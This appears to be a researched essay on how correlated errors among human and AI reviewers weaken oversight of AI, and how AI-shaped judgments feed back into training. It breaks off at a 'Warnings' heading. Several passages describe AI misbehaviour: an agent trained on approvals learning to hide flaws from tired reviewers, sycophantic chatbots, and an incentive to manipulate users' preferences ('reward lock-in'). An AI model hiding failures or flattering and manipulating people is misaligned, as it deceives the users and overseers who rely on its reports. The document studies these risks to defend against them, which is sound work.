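A standard formula from statistics estimates how much a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's errors are no guide to the other's and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Then *n* equally good reviewers are worth

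n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Averaging *n* independent judgments divides the random variation in one judgment by *n*. Correlation makes the variation in that average 1 + (n − 1)r times as large, which has the same effect as having fewer reviewers. Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. Hiring more hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth only 3.3.

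With two reviewers, it is easy to work out what gets past both of them. If each misses a fraction *p* of errors, both miss

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the mistakes in the work they check. If their misses are independent, 4% of the mistakes get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.5, 12% do, so the second reviewer catches only two-fifths of what the first one missed.

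An AI assistant can help each of two reviewers catch more errors and still increase the share that gets past both. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.2, so that 7.2% of errors get past both. With the assistant, each misses only 15%, but because they rely on the same assistant, the correlation rises to 0.5 and 8.6% get past both. An employer that tests its reviewers one at a time would see the individual improvement but not the increase in errors that both miss.

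The effective number is only a summary, and it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They also show that majority decisions can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls, if a few members develop the same weakness. An overseer therefore needs to know which errors people share as well as how many.

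### AI checkers that fail together

Adding AI checkers to a group helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were right on 91% of those. Nine independent judges of similar ability would almost never all be wrong on the same question. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, but disagreement among people explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy.

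Hossain and colleagues tested newer models by asking them to choose the better of two answers. These panels judged the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
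| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the most independent evidence was not the most accurate, because five of its members were much weaker judges. The three strong models are still the better choice for this task. But each was about 92% accurate on its own, so voting together gained them little more than one percentage point. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A company that pays to run all three and treats their agreement as three separate opinions therefore gains more reassurance than accuracy.

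Using models from different companies did not reduce shared errors much in this test. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between the Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. Kohli reports that models in this earlier research agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some tests.

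Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. More capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more two models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, but the high correlations that Hossain and colleagues found fit the trend.

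Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge without an answer key relies on what it has learned, so it tends to accept errors it shares, which is how the second model came to approve the biologist's faulty analysis.

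### Do people who use AI make the same mistakes?

The closest measurement of AI's effect on shared human errors comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. The 576 participants were medical trainees new to diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. The AI was an image classifier that marked a growth and estimated the chance that it was cancerous. The first experiment divided 336 trainees into four groups, which had the AI during a 25-minute training workshop, while diagnosing 30 test scans, both times, or never.

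The researchers then simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors had been independent:

| AI available | Average trainee | Committee | Committee with independent errors | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
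| During the test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

Trainees who used the AI during the test shared fewer errors than those who worked alone. A plausible reason is that novices find the same scans misleading, and the AI, which was right on 25 of the 30, corrected many of those mistakes. When the AI was wrong, these trainees still disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time. In the second experiment, some trainees had the AI for only the first 15 scans. On the remaining 15, their committees fell short by 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 for committees of trainees who had never used it.

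The results for AI in training are less clear, because two measures give conflicting results on whether it made errors more alike. The shortfall was slightly larger than without AI in both experiments, and He and colleagues conclude that such training makes novices approach cases more uniformly. But they also counted how many others in the same group had made each trainee's mistakes, and in the first experiment that number fell from 47 without AI to 41 with AI in training. A rough conversion of these counts, allowing for each group's accuracy, gives an error correlation of about 0.36 without AI, 0.29 with AI in training only and 0.09 with AI during the test only.

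The experiments show that AI can make human errors less alike, but a chatbot may not have the same effect. The image classifier had learned from more than 40,000 cases diagnosed by laboratory tests on tissue, a source of truth that the trainees lacked. A chatbot learns mostly from what people write, including their misconceptions. The trainees could also see the whole scan, while someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a long document may never look at the document.

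*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for chatbots' influence on people who forecast world events on the website Metaculus. The errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The figure for models is probably inflated, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

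Spiro then compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, using forecasts from before that month and from February 2023 onwards. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, but no more than its growing accuracy would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and few forecasters can have relied heavily on a chatbot so soon after the launch. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' answers.

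Even before ChatGPT, the forecasters tended to go wrong on the same subjects as the models. The comparison covered only five subject areas, so the pattern could be chance. If the pattern is real, people and models can share errors simply because the models learned from people. A human reviewer who has never used AI may then be a less independent check than she appears.

No one seems to have measured whether months of chatbot use make the errors of people who review code, analyses or documents more alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of how AI help affects the diversity of scientific reviewers' opinions, and whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on. Any trial that plants errors in AI work could collect the necessary data by giving everyone the same faults and recording who missed which. Average scores are not enough, because two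 groups can catch the same share of faults even if the members of one all miss the same faults and the members of the other miss different ones.

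## Do shaped judgments return to the models?

When two reviewers miss an error because they share a blind spot, the error can do harm a second time if their approval helps train the next model. Without this feedback, models influence people but the effect doesn't build up from one model to the next. People's judgments can reach a model through the text they write, the ratings and approvals they give, and the rules and tests they draft. Nobody seems to have traced a single belief from a model to a person and back into a model by any of these routes.

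### Text that people write

Some text certainly returns to the models, because developers train on published writing, and people publish plenty that they wrote with a chatbot or about one. This is how the behaviour of Bing's hostile "Sydney" persona could appear in another company's model. It is much less clear whether ordinary opinions return in large enough amounts to narrow the range of what people think.

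Qiu and colleagues looked for such narrowing in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through one website over a year. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the trunk. A sugar tax might share a small branch with a petrol tax but meet baptism only at the trunk.

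To measure diversity, the researchers take two concepts at random, find the smallest branch that contains both, and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. If *R* is the average result over many pairs, then

diversity = 1 − log R / log (size of the tree).

The score is 1 if random pairs of concepts meet only at the trunk and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if everyone's ideas fall within a single branch of a thousand concepts. It is also about 0.5 if 999 pairs in every 1,000 have nothing in common and the other is an exact repeat, because the repeat counts as a million. A surge of interest in a single topic, such as an election, could therefore lower the score a lot even if most people's ideas stayed as varied as before.

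Qiu and colleagues focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They tested whether the trend in diversity suddenly changed slope on the dates when the website switched to newer versions of the models. Most other influences, such as a slow change in who uses the site, should bend the trend gradually.

The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches the researchers could test, though other measures were inconclusive for one of the GPT-3.5 switches. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and how long each person had been using the site. All six versions of this test pointed to less diversity after updates, but only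 two were statistically significant, and neither used the main measure. All six also drew on the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be.

Several other things could have produced these patterns. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, which Qiu and colleagues think could explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A new version may also be better at different tasks, so people bring it different questions. With only three dates, an unrelated event near one of them could also have affected the results. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

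A bigger difficulty in showing a loop is that WildChat contains no information about what OpenAI trained its models on. A sudden change at an update suggests that the new model affects what people write, but a loop also requires the new model to have learned from people whom the old one influenced. A model that had learned only from textbooks could produce the same break in the trend if it gave more uniform answers than its predecessor.

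### Ratings that users give

Ratings can return to the models more directly than essays do, because developers can collect them for training. People may reward answers that leave them with worse judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models would, and the others used one that did not endorse them.

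People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Across the three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

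These experiments compared flattering replies with disapproving ones rather than neutral ones, so people may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding praise. This hardly matters for training, since the flattering answer scores higher either way. A more serious limit is that participants judged replies about their own conduct, or conduct they imagined as their own. A paid rater comparing two answers about a stranger's quarrel has less reason to want the stranger to be right, so the experiments are better evidence about ratings from users than from paid workers.

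Data from real users are consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to form a false belief, adopt a moral judgment that wasn't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they examined. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these outcomes received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

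The pattern changed when conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Thumbs-up ratings were well below average when users had, for example, sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, but above average when users had adopted a false belief. Most of those users still held the belief, so they saw nothing to complain about. A developer who trained on such ratings would discourage the harms that users noticed but encourage the ones they didn't.

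These comparisons can't show that users liked the risky replies because they were risky. People choose whether to leave a rating, the rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this preference appears in a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in training. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers and picked the one that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model had strongly reflected users' preference for such answers, this selection should have made them more common, but it did not change their share much. Thumbs ratings may have counted for little in that model's training, or other data may have outweighed them. Either way, a bias in what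 users like does not automatically produce an equal bias in what a developer trains for.

### Ratings from paid workers

Some paid raters probably let a chatbot choose for them. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI when they weren't supposed to, and online raters paid by the task have a similar reason to save time. There seems to be no good public estimate of how many preference raters do this. When a rater does, the developer gets a model's judgment instead of the human one it paid for, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

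Other workers see AI suggestions because the job includes them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 paid online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Workers caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that could be recognised only by understanding the reporting rules.

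No group worked without suggestions, and some of the tables were hard, so the experiment can't show how many of these misses the suggestions caused. But it does show which errors this kind of checking is likely to miss and leave in a dataset. They resemble the biologist's, which also looked fine to anyone who didn't know the rule.

Workers who had to type in the correct figure for each error they flagged caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics. If daily use makes people view AI more favourably, their ratings could become more lenient without any loss of skill, though Beck and colleagues did not test that.

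All this assumes that a rating expresses a judgment. In one public dataset, the same person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings record answers people make up on the spot. In a second dataset, they examined three pairs of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. When one person rated the harmfulness of both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

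Both datasets use scores from 0 to 100. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than giving a score, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. It is most doubtful that preferences are stable on questions of value, where no program can check the answers.

Unstable ratings weaken the return of shaped judgments to the models but don't stop it. Suppose half the raters choose at random and the other half choose the more confident of two answers 60% of the time. The confident answer is still chosen 55% of the time overall, so training still favours it. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, a program trained on people's inconsistent answers even ended up more biased than the people were. Unstable judgments may also be easier to shape, since someone who makes up her mind on the spot may rely on whatever she read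 last, including a chatbot's answer.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies similar reasoning to stress. Raters' moods average out as ratings accumulate if they vary at random, but if working conditions push everyone's judgment in the same direction, collecting more ratings only measures the shifted judgment more precisely. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and has no evidence yet that it happens.

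### When a system can change the preferences it learns from

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when they aren't. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first one he sees, so the system loses 100 points. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system then gains 100 points for each later one. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time and has at least three steps, it will score higher by converting him than by leaving him alone.

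Scoring every step by his original preferences protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

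The mathematics proves that an incentive exists, but it doesn't show that any particular chatbot acts on it. The incentive is strongest when one system interacts with the same person for a long time and learns from their reactions, as a video recommender does. It is weaker when a paid worker compares two short answers and never sees the system again. Carroll and colleagues agree that having a system consider fewer steps ahead can help, but they show that this creates other incentives to influence people. The problem would grow if developers trained assistants on months of each user's reactions.

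A loop can operate even if nothing rewards the system for changing raters' views. If AI has caused those views to drift, the next round of training will pick up the drifted views.

### The approval loop in numbers

The loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which tired overseers approve work they haven't examined, needs no change in belief at all. They set it out in words, but a small calculation shows how it could turn training against honesty. Suppose an agent fails at part of a task. It can report the failure, and users approve such reports 60% of the time because partial work is often good enough. Or it can present the work as complete. Users then reject it if they find the flaw and approve it if they don't, so

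approval rate for a hidden flaw = 1 − share of flaws that reviewers catch.

| | Reviewers catch 90% of flaws | Reviewers catch 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports the failure | 60% approved | 60% approved |
| Agent hides the flaw | 10% approved | 70% approved |

Training that rewards approval favours honest reports when reviewers are alert enough to catch more than 40% of flaws. When reviewers are tired and catch fewer, it favours reports that hide flaws. This can happen even if nobody wants it and the agent doesn't intend to deceive, because training makes any behaviour that earned approval more common.

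The developer might mistake the change for progress because the approval rate goes up. Out of 100 failed tasks, honest reporting gets 60 approvals and concealment gets 70, but the number of flaws that nobody knows about rises from none to 70. Users who see fewer reports of failure may also conclude that the agent has improved and check it less, which further increases the advantage of concealment.

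The figures are invented, but a catch rate below 40% is plausible. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even though these were in plain sight, and hidden flaws are harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, but that research doesn't show that tired reviewers caused the behaviour.

Users could make concealment less rewarding by approving honest reports of failure more often. If they approved 80% of those reports, hiding flaws would earn more approvals only when reviewers caught fewer than 20% of the hidden flaws. Developers could also penalize concealment. Suppose an approval earns one point, an ordinary rejection earns nothing and a hidden flaw that someone finds loses a point. At a 30% catch rate, concealment then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, while an honest report earns 0.6. But developers can apply the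 penalty only if they know that the agent hid the flaw, which a simple log of approvals and rejections doesn't record.

How much this matters depends on whether developers train on approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Evaluation can influence training, because a company tends to keep the version that scores best, but it does so less directly than using each approval as a reward.

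### Rules and tests written with AI help

Developers increasingly train models on written principles as well as ratings. A single sentence in those principles can affect more answers than any rater could, because a model may apply it to millions of them. If the people who write the principles have picked up their views from AI, those views can return to the models through very little text.

Some evidence suggests that AI influences the opinions behind such rules. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, people changed their views on how chatbots should behave after talking to one. Sharma and colleagues mention that some British members of parliament appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches, but this doesn't show that AI has influenced legislation. Nobody seems to have traced a rule for AI back to a chatbot's suggestion.

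AI's role in writing tests is easier to see. In Sharma and colleagues' test of the preference model, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the candidate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied to them, and a grader based on Opus selected the prompts that most often produced bad answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered those prompts and Opus judged the answers. If all Claude models fail to detect some way of taking over a user's judgment, this test would probably miss it. Qiu and colleagues also used a GPT model to identify value-laden concepts, and Cheng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether replies endorsed the user.

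Researchers have good reasons to use AI this way, since nobody could read 1.5 million conversations, and Sharma's and Cheng's teams both validated their AI judges. None of this shows that AI has distorted a result. But people who design tests with a model's help can adopt its standard for what counts as a mistake, and later models then have to meet that standard. Outsiders can at least read published rules and tests and object to the wording, which they can't do with private ratings.

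### What weakens the return flow

Developers have been adding sources of training besides human ratings. The source most independent of human raters is work that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether training on such work will make human feedback less important, but argue that developers still need human judgment for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Some tasks that seem to depend on judgment may be checkable, such as deciding whether to drop an outlier. A developer could generate thousands of datasets in which two groups don't differ, have the agent analyse them and count how often it reports a difference. At the usual threshold for significance, an agent that analysed the data soundly would report one about 5% of the time, and an agent that dropped inconvenient samples would do so more often. This test would have caught the biologist's error without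 relying on anyone who shared it, but it wouldn't help with questions of value.

AI-generated ratings aren't affected by reviewer fatigue, but they have their own biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers they see first and answers from models similar to themselves. Adding a few human ratings doesn't fix this. If AI judges pick the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people do so in 55%, combining 100,000 AI ratings with 1,000 human ones gives a combined rate of 69.9%.

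Xia and colleagues instead have the AI judge rate the same pairs that people rated, measure how the two sets of ratings differ, and subtract the estimated bias during training. In the example, that would remove the 15 points. In their experiments on summaries, dialogue and the tone of generated text, the corrected models performed almost as well as ones trained entirely on human ratings. But the method assumes that the human ratings are right. If AI has already changed what those people prefer, the corrected models will learn the changed preferences.

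Written principles share that weakness, though they change less often than a rater's judgments. An AI judge may also preserve older human judgments from its training, which slows the loop without removing its influence.

Developers can also guard against this by selecting training text carefully, and the effect depends on what they select. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20% as many of the book's rarer words as at the start. The figure was 49% with 10% fresh human text in each generation, and 75% with 30%. When Le also kept all the earlier text, no rare words disappeared.

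Filtering could make the loss much worse. When Le kept the generated text to which a separate model of Darwin's prose assigned the highest probability, only 2% of the rare words remained, compared with 20% when he kept a random half. Text that is highly probable under a model tends to resemble everything else. Large commercial models differ greatly from this simple one, and losing rare words isn't the same as losing minority opinions, but the result is a warning against using the probabilities from one model to choose the next one's training data.

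Filters also can't detect every shaped judgment. A developer may be able to exclude text that a chatbot wrote, but if the biologist writes a guide to outliers herself, it will pass the filter because a human wrote it.

### What developers could find out

Developers have most of the information needed to judge how strong the loop is. They know which ratings, approvals and conversations they used to train each model and how much weight each source had. If approvals had no weight in training, the approval loop could work only through evaluation. Developers or their contractors may also know who gave each rating, how long that person had been working as a rater and which tasks they had done before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public preference datasets usually lack this history and don't always identify raters reliably.

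One cheap check would be to ask raters to compare the same pairs of answers every six months. If their choices moved towards the tendencies of the latest models, and the choices of people who rarely use AI did not, that would suggest AI was changing the ratings. Developers would need to plan ahead, because they don't keep all their data. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated ones to study changes over time.

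A stronger test would follow one known error from a model to its users' judgments and then into a model trained on those judgments. Companies often release a new version gradually, so some users keep the old one for a while. Suppose the old version improperly drops outliers and the new one no longer does. The developer could choose at random which users switch first, then ask both groups to rate the same set of analyses. It would then train two copies of a small model, one on each group's ratings, and count how often each copy improperly dropped outliers.

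If the old version made the error ten percentage points more often than the new one, and the copy trained on ratings from the old version's users made it two points more often than the other copy, a fifth of the difference would have returned. A fifth of that fifth would return in the next round, so the error would soon die out. If twelve points returned instead of two, the error would grow with each round. Qiu and colleagues' formal model depends on the same kind of ratio, but they could not measure it.

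Outside researchers could do part of this work. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes chatbot answers for a random half of volunteers. A university could then train a small open model on the volunteers' ratings. This would not show how much such ratings affect a commercial model, which only its developer knows.

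## Can independent checking be preserved?

The loop is weaker where people can still check AI work for themselves, because an error they catch goes no further. Most proposals for preserving that ability target one of three links: what AI does to people, how well people judge AI, or how their judgments shape later systems. Researchers have tried only some of these proposals on people who check AI work.

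| Remedy | Link it acts on | Main cost | Tried on people checking AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critiques, evidence and debates | How people judge AI | Dependence on the helper | Yes, mostly on single answers |
| Recording one's own view first | How people judge AI | Time, and users dislike it | Yes, on AI advice, but hardly on agents |
| Warnings | What AI does to people | Almost nothing | No, only on political persuasion |
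| Minimum unaided practice | What AI does to people | Working hours | No, but pilots and reactor operators must do it |
| Planted errors | How people judge AI | Test cases, and monitoring of staff | Yes, in experiments |
| Separate roles and rotation | How people judge AI, and which judgments reach training | Extra staff | No controlled trial |
| School restrictions | What AI does to people | Lost tutoring | No |

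### Judging with an AI's help

An AI helper can make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after questioning an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always correct. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have scored higher by always copying its answers.

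But copying would have caught none of the model's errors, and catching errors is an overseer's job. The model's original answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions. People got 72 of those 192 questions right, but in 20 of these cases the model had given the right answer when they asked it. In 40 cases they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. They also ended up wrong or undecided on nearly a fifth of the questions that the model had answered correctly. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better where the model was wrong.

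Debate between two AI systems could help a judge who starts out mistaken. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements about the subject, taking three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

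Debate raised people's accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to a little above it. They had also started ten points lower than the people with a single adviser, so part of the gain may be recovery from a poor start. When the researchers asked about a related fact that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be random variation. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after people heard from a single adviser. Hearing both sides seems to help people more than hearing one adviser, though it doesn't make them reliable.

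Several judges did better than one when Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. A company that replaced its human judges with a cheaper model might therefore lose the benefit.

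The most encouraging result on checking AI work comes from dividing the task between people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checker each judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see evidence that the AI had found online, which implies that they were right on about 85% of those 280 sentences.

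People followed the assistant too readily when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence along with the evidence. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as people got better at the task, and by then the kinds of help that included the assistant's own judgment made their performance worse. An employer would have to keep retesting its reviewers with and without the assistant, since help that works at first may later do harm.

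In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found that evidence also helped people check court paperwork. They asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against a list of legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that recommended a decision on each requirement and cited the relevant lines of the file. These students were right about five percentage points more often and took 26% less time. They usually did better than the assistant alone, although they accepted some mistakes that unaided students avoided. The students were checking cases filed by debt buyers, so the study did not test oversight of AI. But the gain makes sense for any long document, because confirming a payment date takes much less time than finding it in 55 pages.

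### When the helper makes the same mistake

If people check only the doubtful cases, the AI checker's confident errors remain. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which no person would see in the combined system. An AI checker is likely to be confident when it repeats a misconception that is common in training text. If people also checked a random 5% of the confident verdicts, they would add about 82 sentences to the 280 they already check. Around six of those 82 verdicts would be wrong, which is enough to alert the developer to a problem, provided the people checking don't share the misconception.

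Debate has a related weakness. Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to argue for the true statement. In real work, nobody knows in advance which point needs an opponent. If both systems learned from text that treats dropping outliers as normal, neither is likely to bring it up.

People may also adopt the AI helper's findings as their own. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five reviewers who checked 60 AI-made video advertisements. With AI findings on the screen, a majority of the reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. With the findings hidden, reviewers marked 26% of scenes on average. A majority verdict and an average aren't strictly comparable, and some of the extra marks may have been real faults that reviewers missed without help, especially since one reviewer's attention faded without the findings. Still, the size of the gap suggests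 that the AI's findings determined much of what the reviewers reported. Reviews also took longer with the findings, at a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9 without them.

A small trial of academic peer review suggests that a shared AI critique could make reviewers' ratings more alike. Four people who rated a paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) leaves open how far the critique anchored people's ratings, and a trial with only one rated paper can't settle the question. But an editor who saw four nearly identical scores might take them for strong agreement, when correlated errors could make them worth little more than one opinion. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second model can both be wrong because they consult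 the same incorrect reference material.

Researchers at AI companies already depend on the systems whose work they check. For example, Claude models wrote the conversations and judged the answers when Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models.

As long as AI agents often fail at research tasks, researchers have good reason to check the results and get plenty of practice at it. If the agents become more reliable, researchers will have less reason to check and less practice. This matters most when an agent watches a training run, because it is then helping to oversee the next model. If the agent misses a warning sign and the researcher has stopped looking at the charts herself, nobody will act on the warning. An agent's success rate doesn't measure how often researchers notice its failures, but a company could measure that by planting a few failures among real tasks.

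### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to make her use it before the AI can influence it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

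That dislike makes the remedy hard to sell. A company that adds a pause to its agent may lose customers to one that doesn't, and preference training would push the model towards removing it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still recommend the approach for high-stakes decisions. They also suggest asking the reviewer, for example, what evidence would change her mind. An employer can require these steps even if its staff dislike them, but a company selling a consumer product has to keep its users.

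Having people record their own view before they see the AI's answer doesn't guarantee that their final decision is independent. Recchia and colleagues had everyone answer before consulting the model, and people still moved towards its answer when it was wrong. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, participants gave their own answer first each time and still picked up the program's bias. People's first answers may be independent initially, but after many cases the AI may have influenced those too.

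The record itself is still valuable because an employer that keeps both answers can see how often reviewers change their minds, whether they were right to, and whether their first answers drift towards the AI's over time. A developer could also train on the first answers instead of the revised ones, which would reduce the AI's influence on its own training data. Recording a first answer would take little time for a radiologist who reads one scan at a time, but it would be impossible for someone overseeing an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. She could at most write down what she expects a plan to contain before reading it.

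Checking an AI's work closely can be unpleasant. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many errors people caught. Concentrating on known weaknesses also has the same drawback as sending people only the doubtful cases. But reviewers who find the task frustrating are unlikely to keep doing it well, so an employer should probably ask for careful checks of a sample rather than quick checks of everything.

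### Warnings

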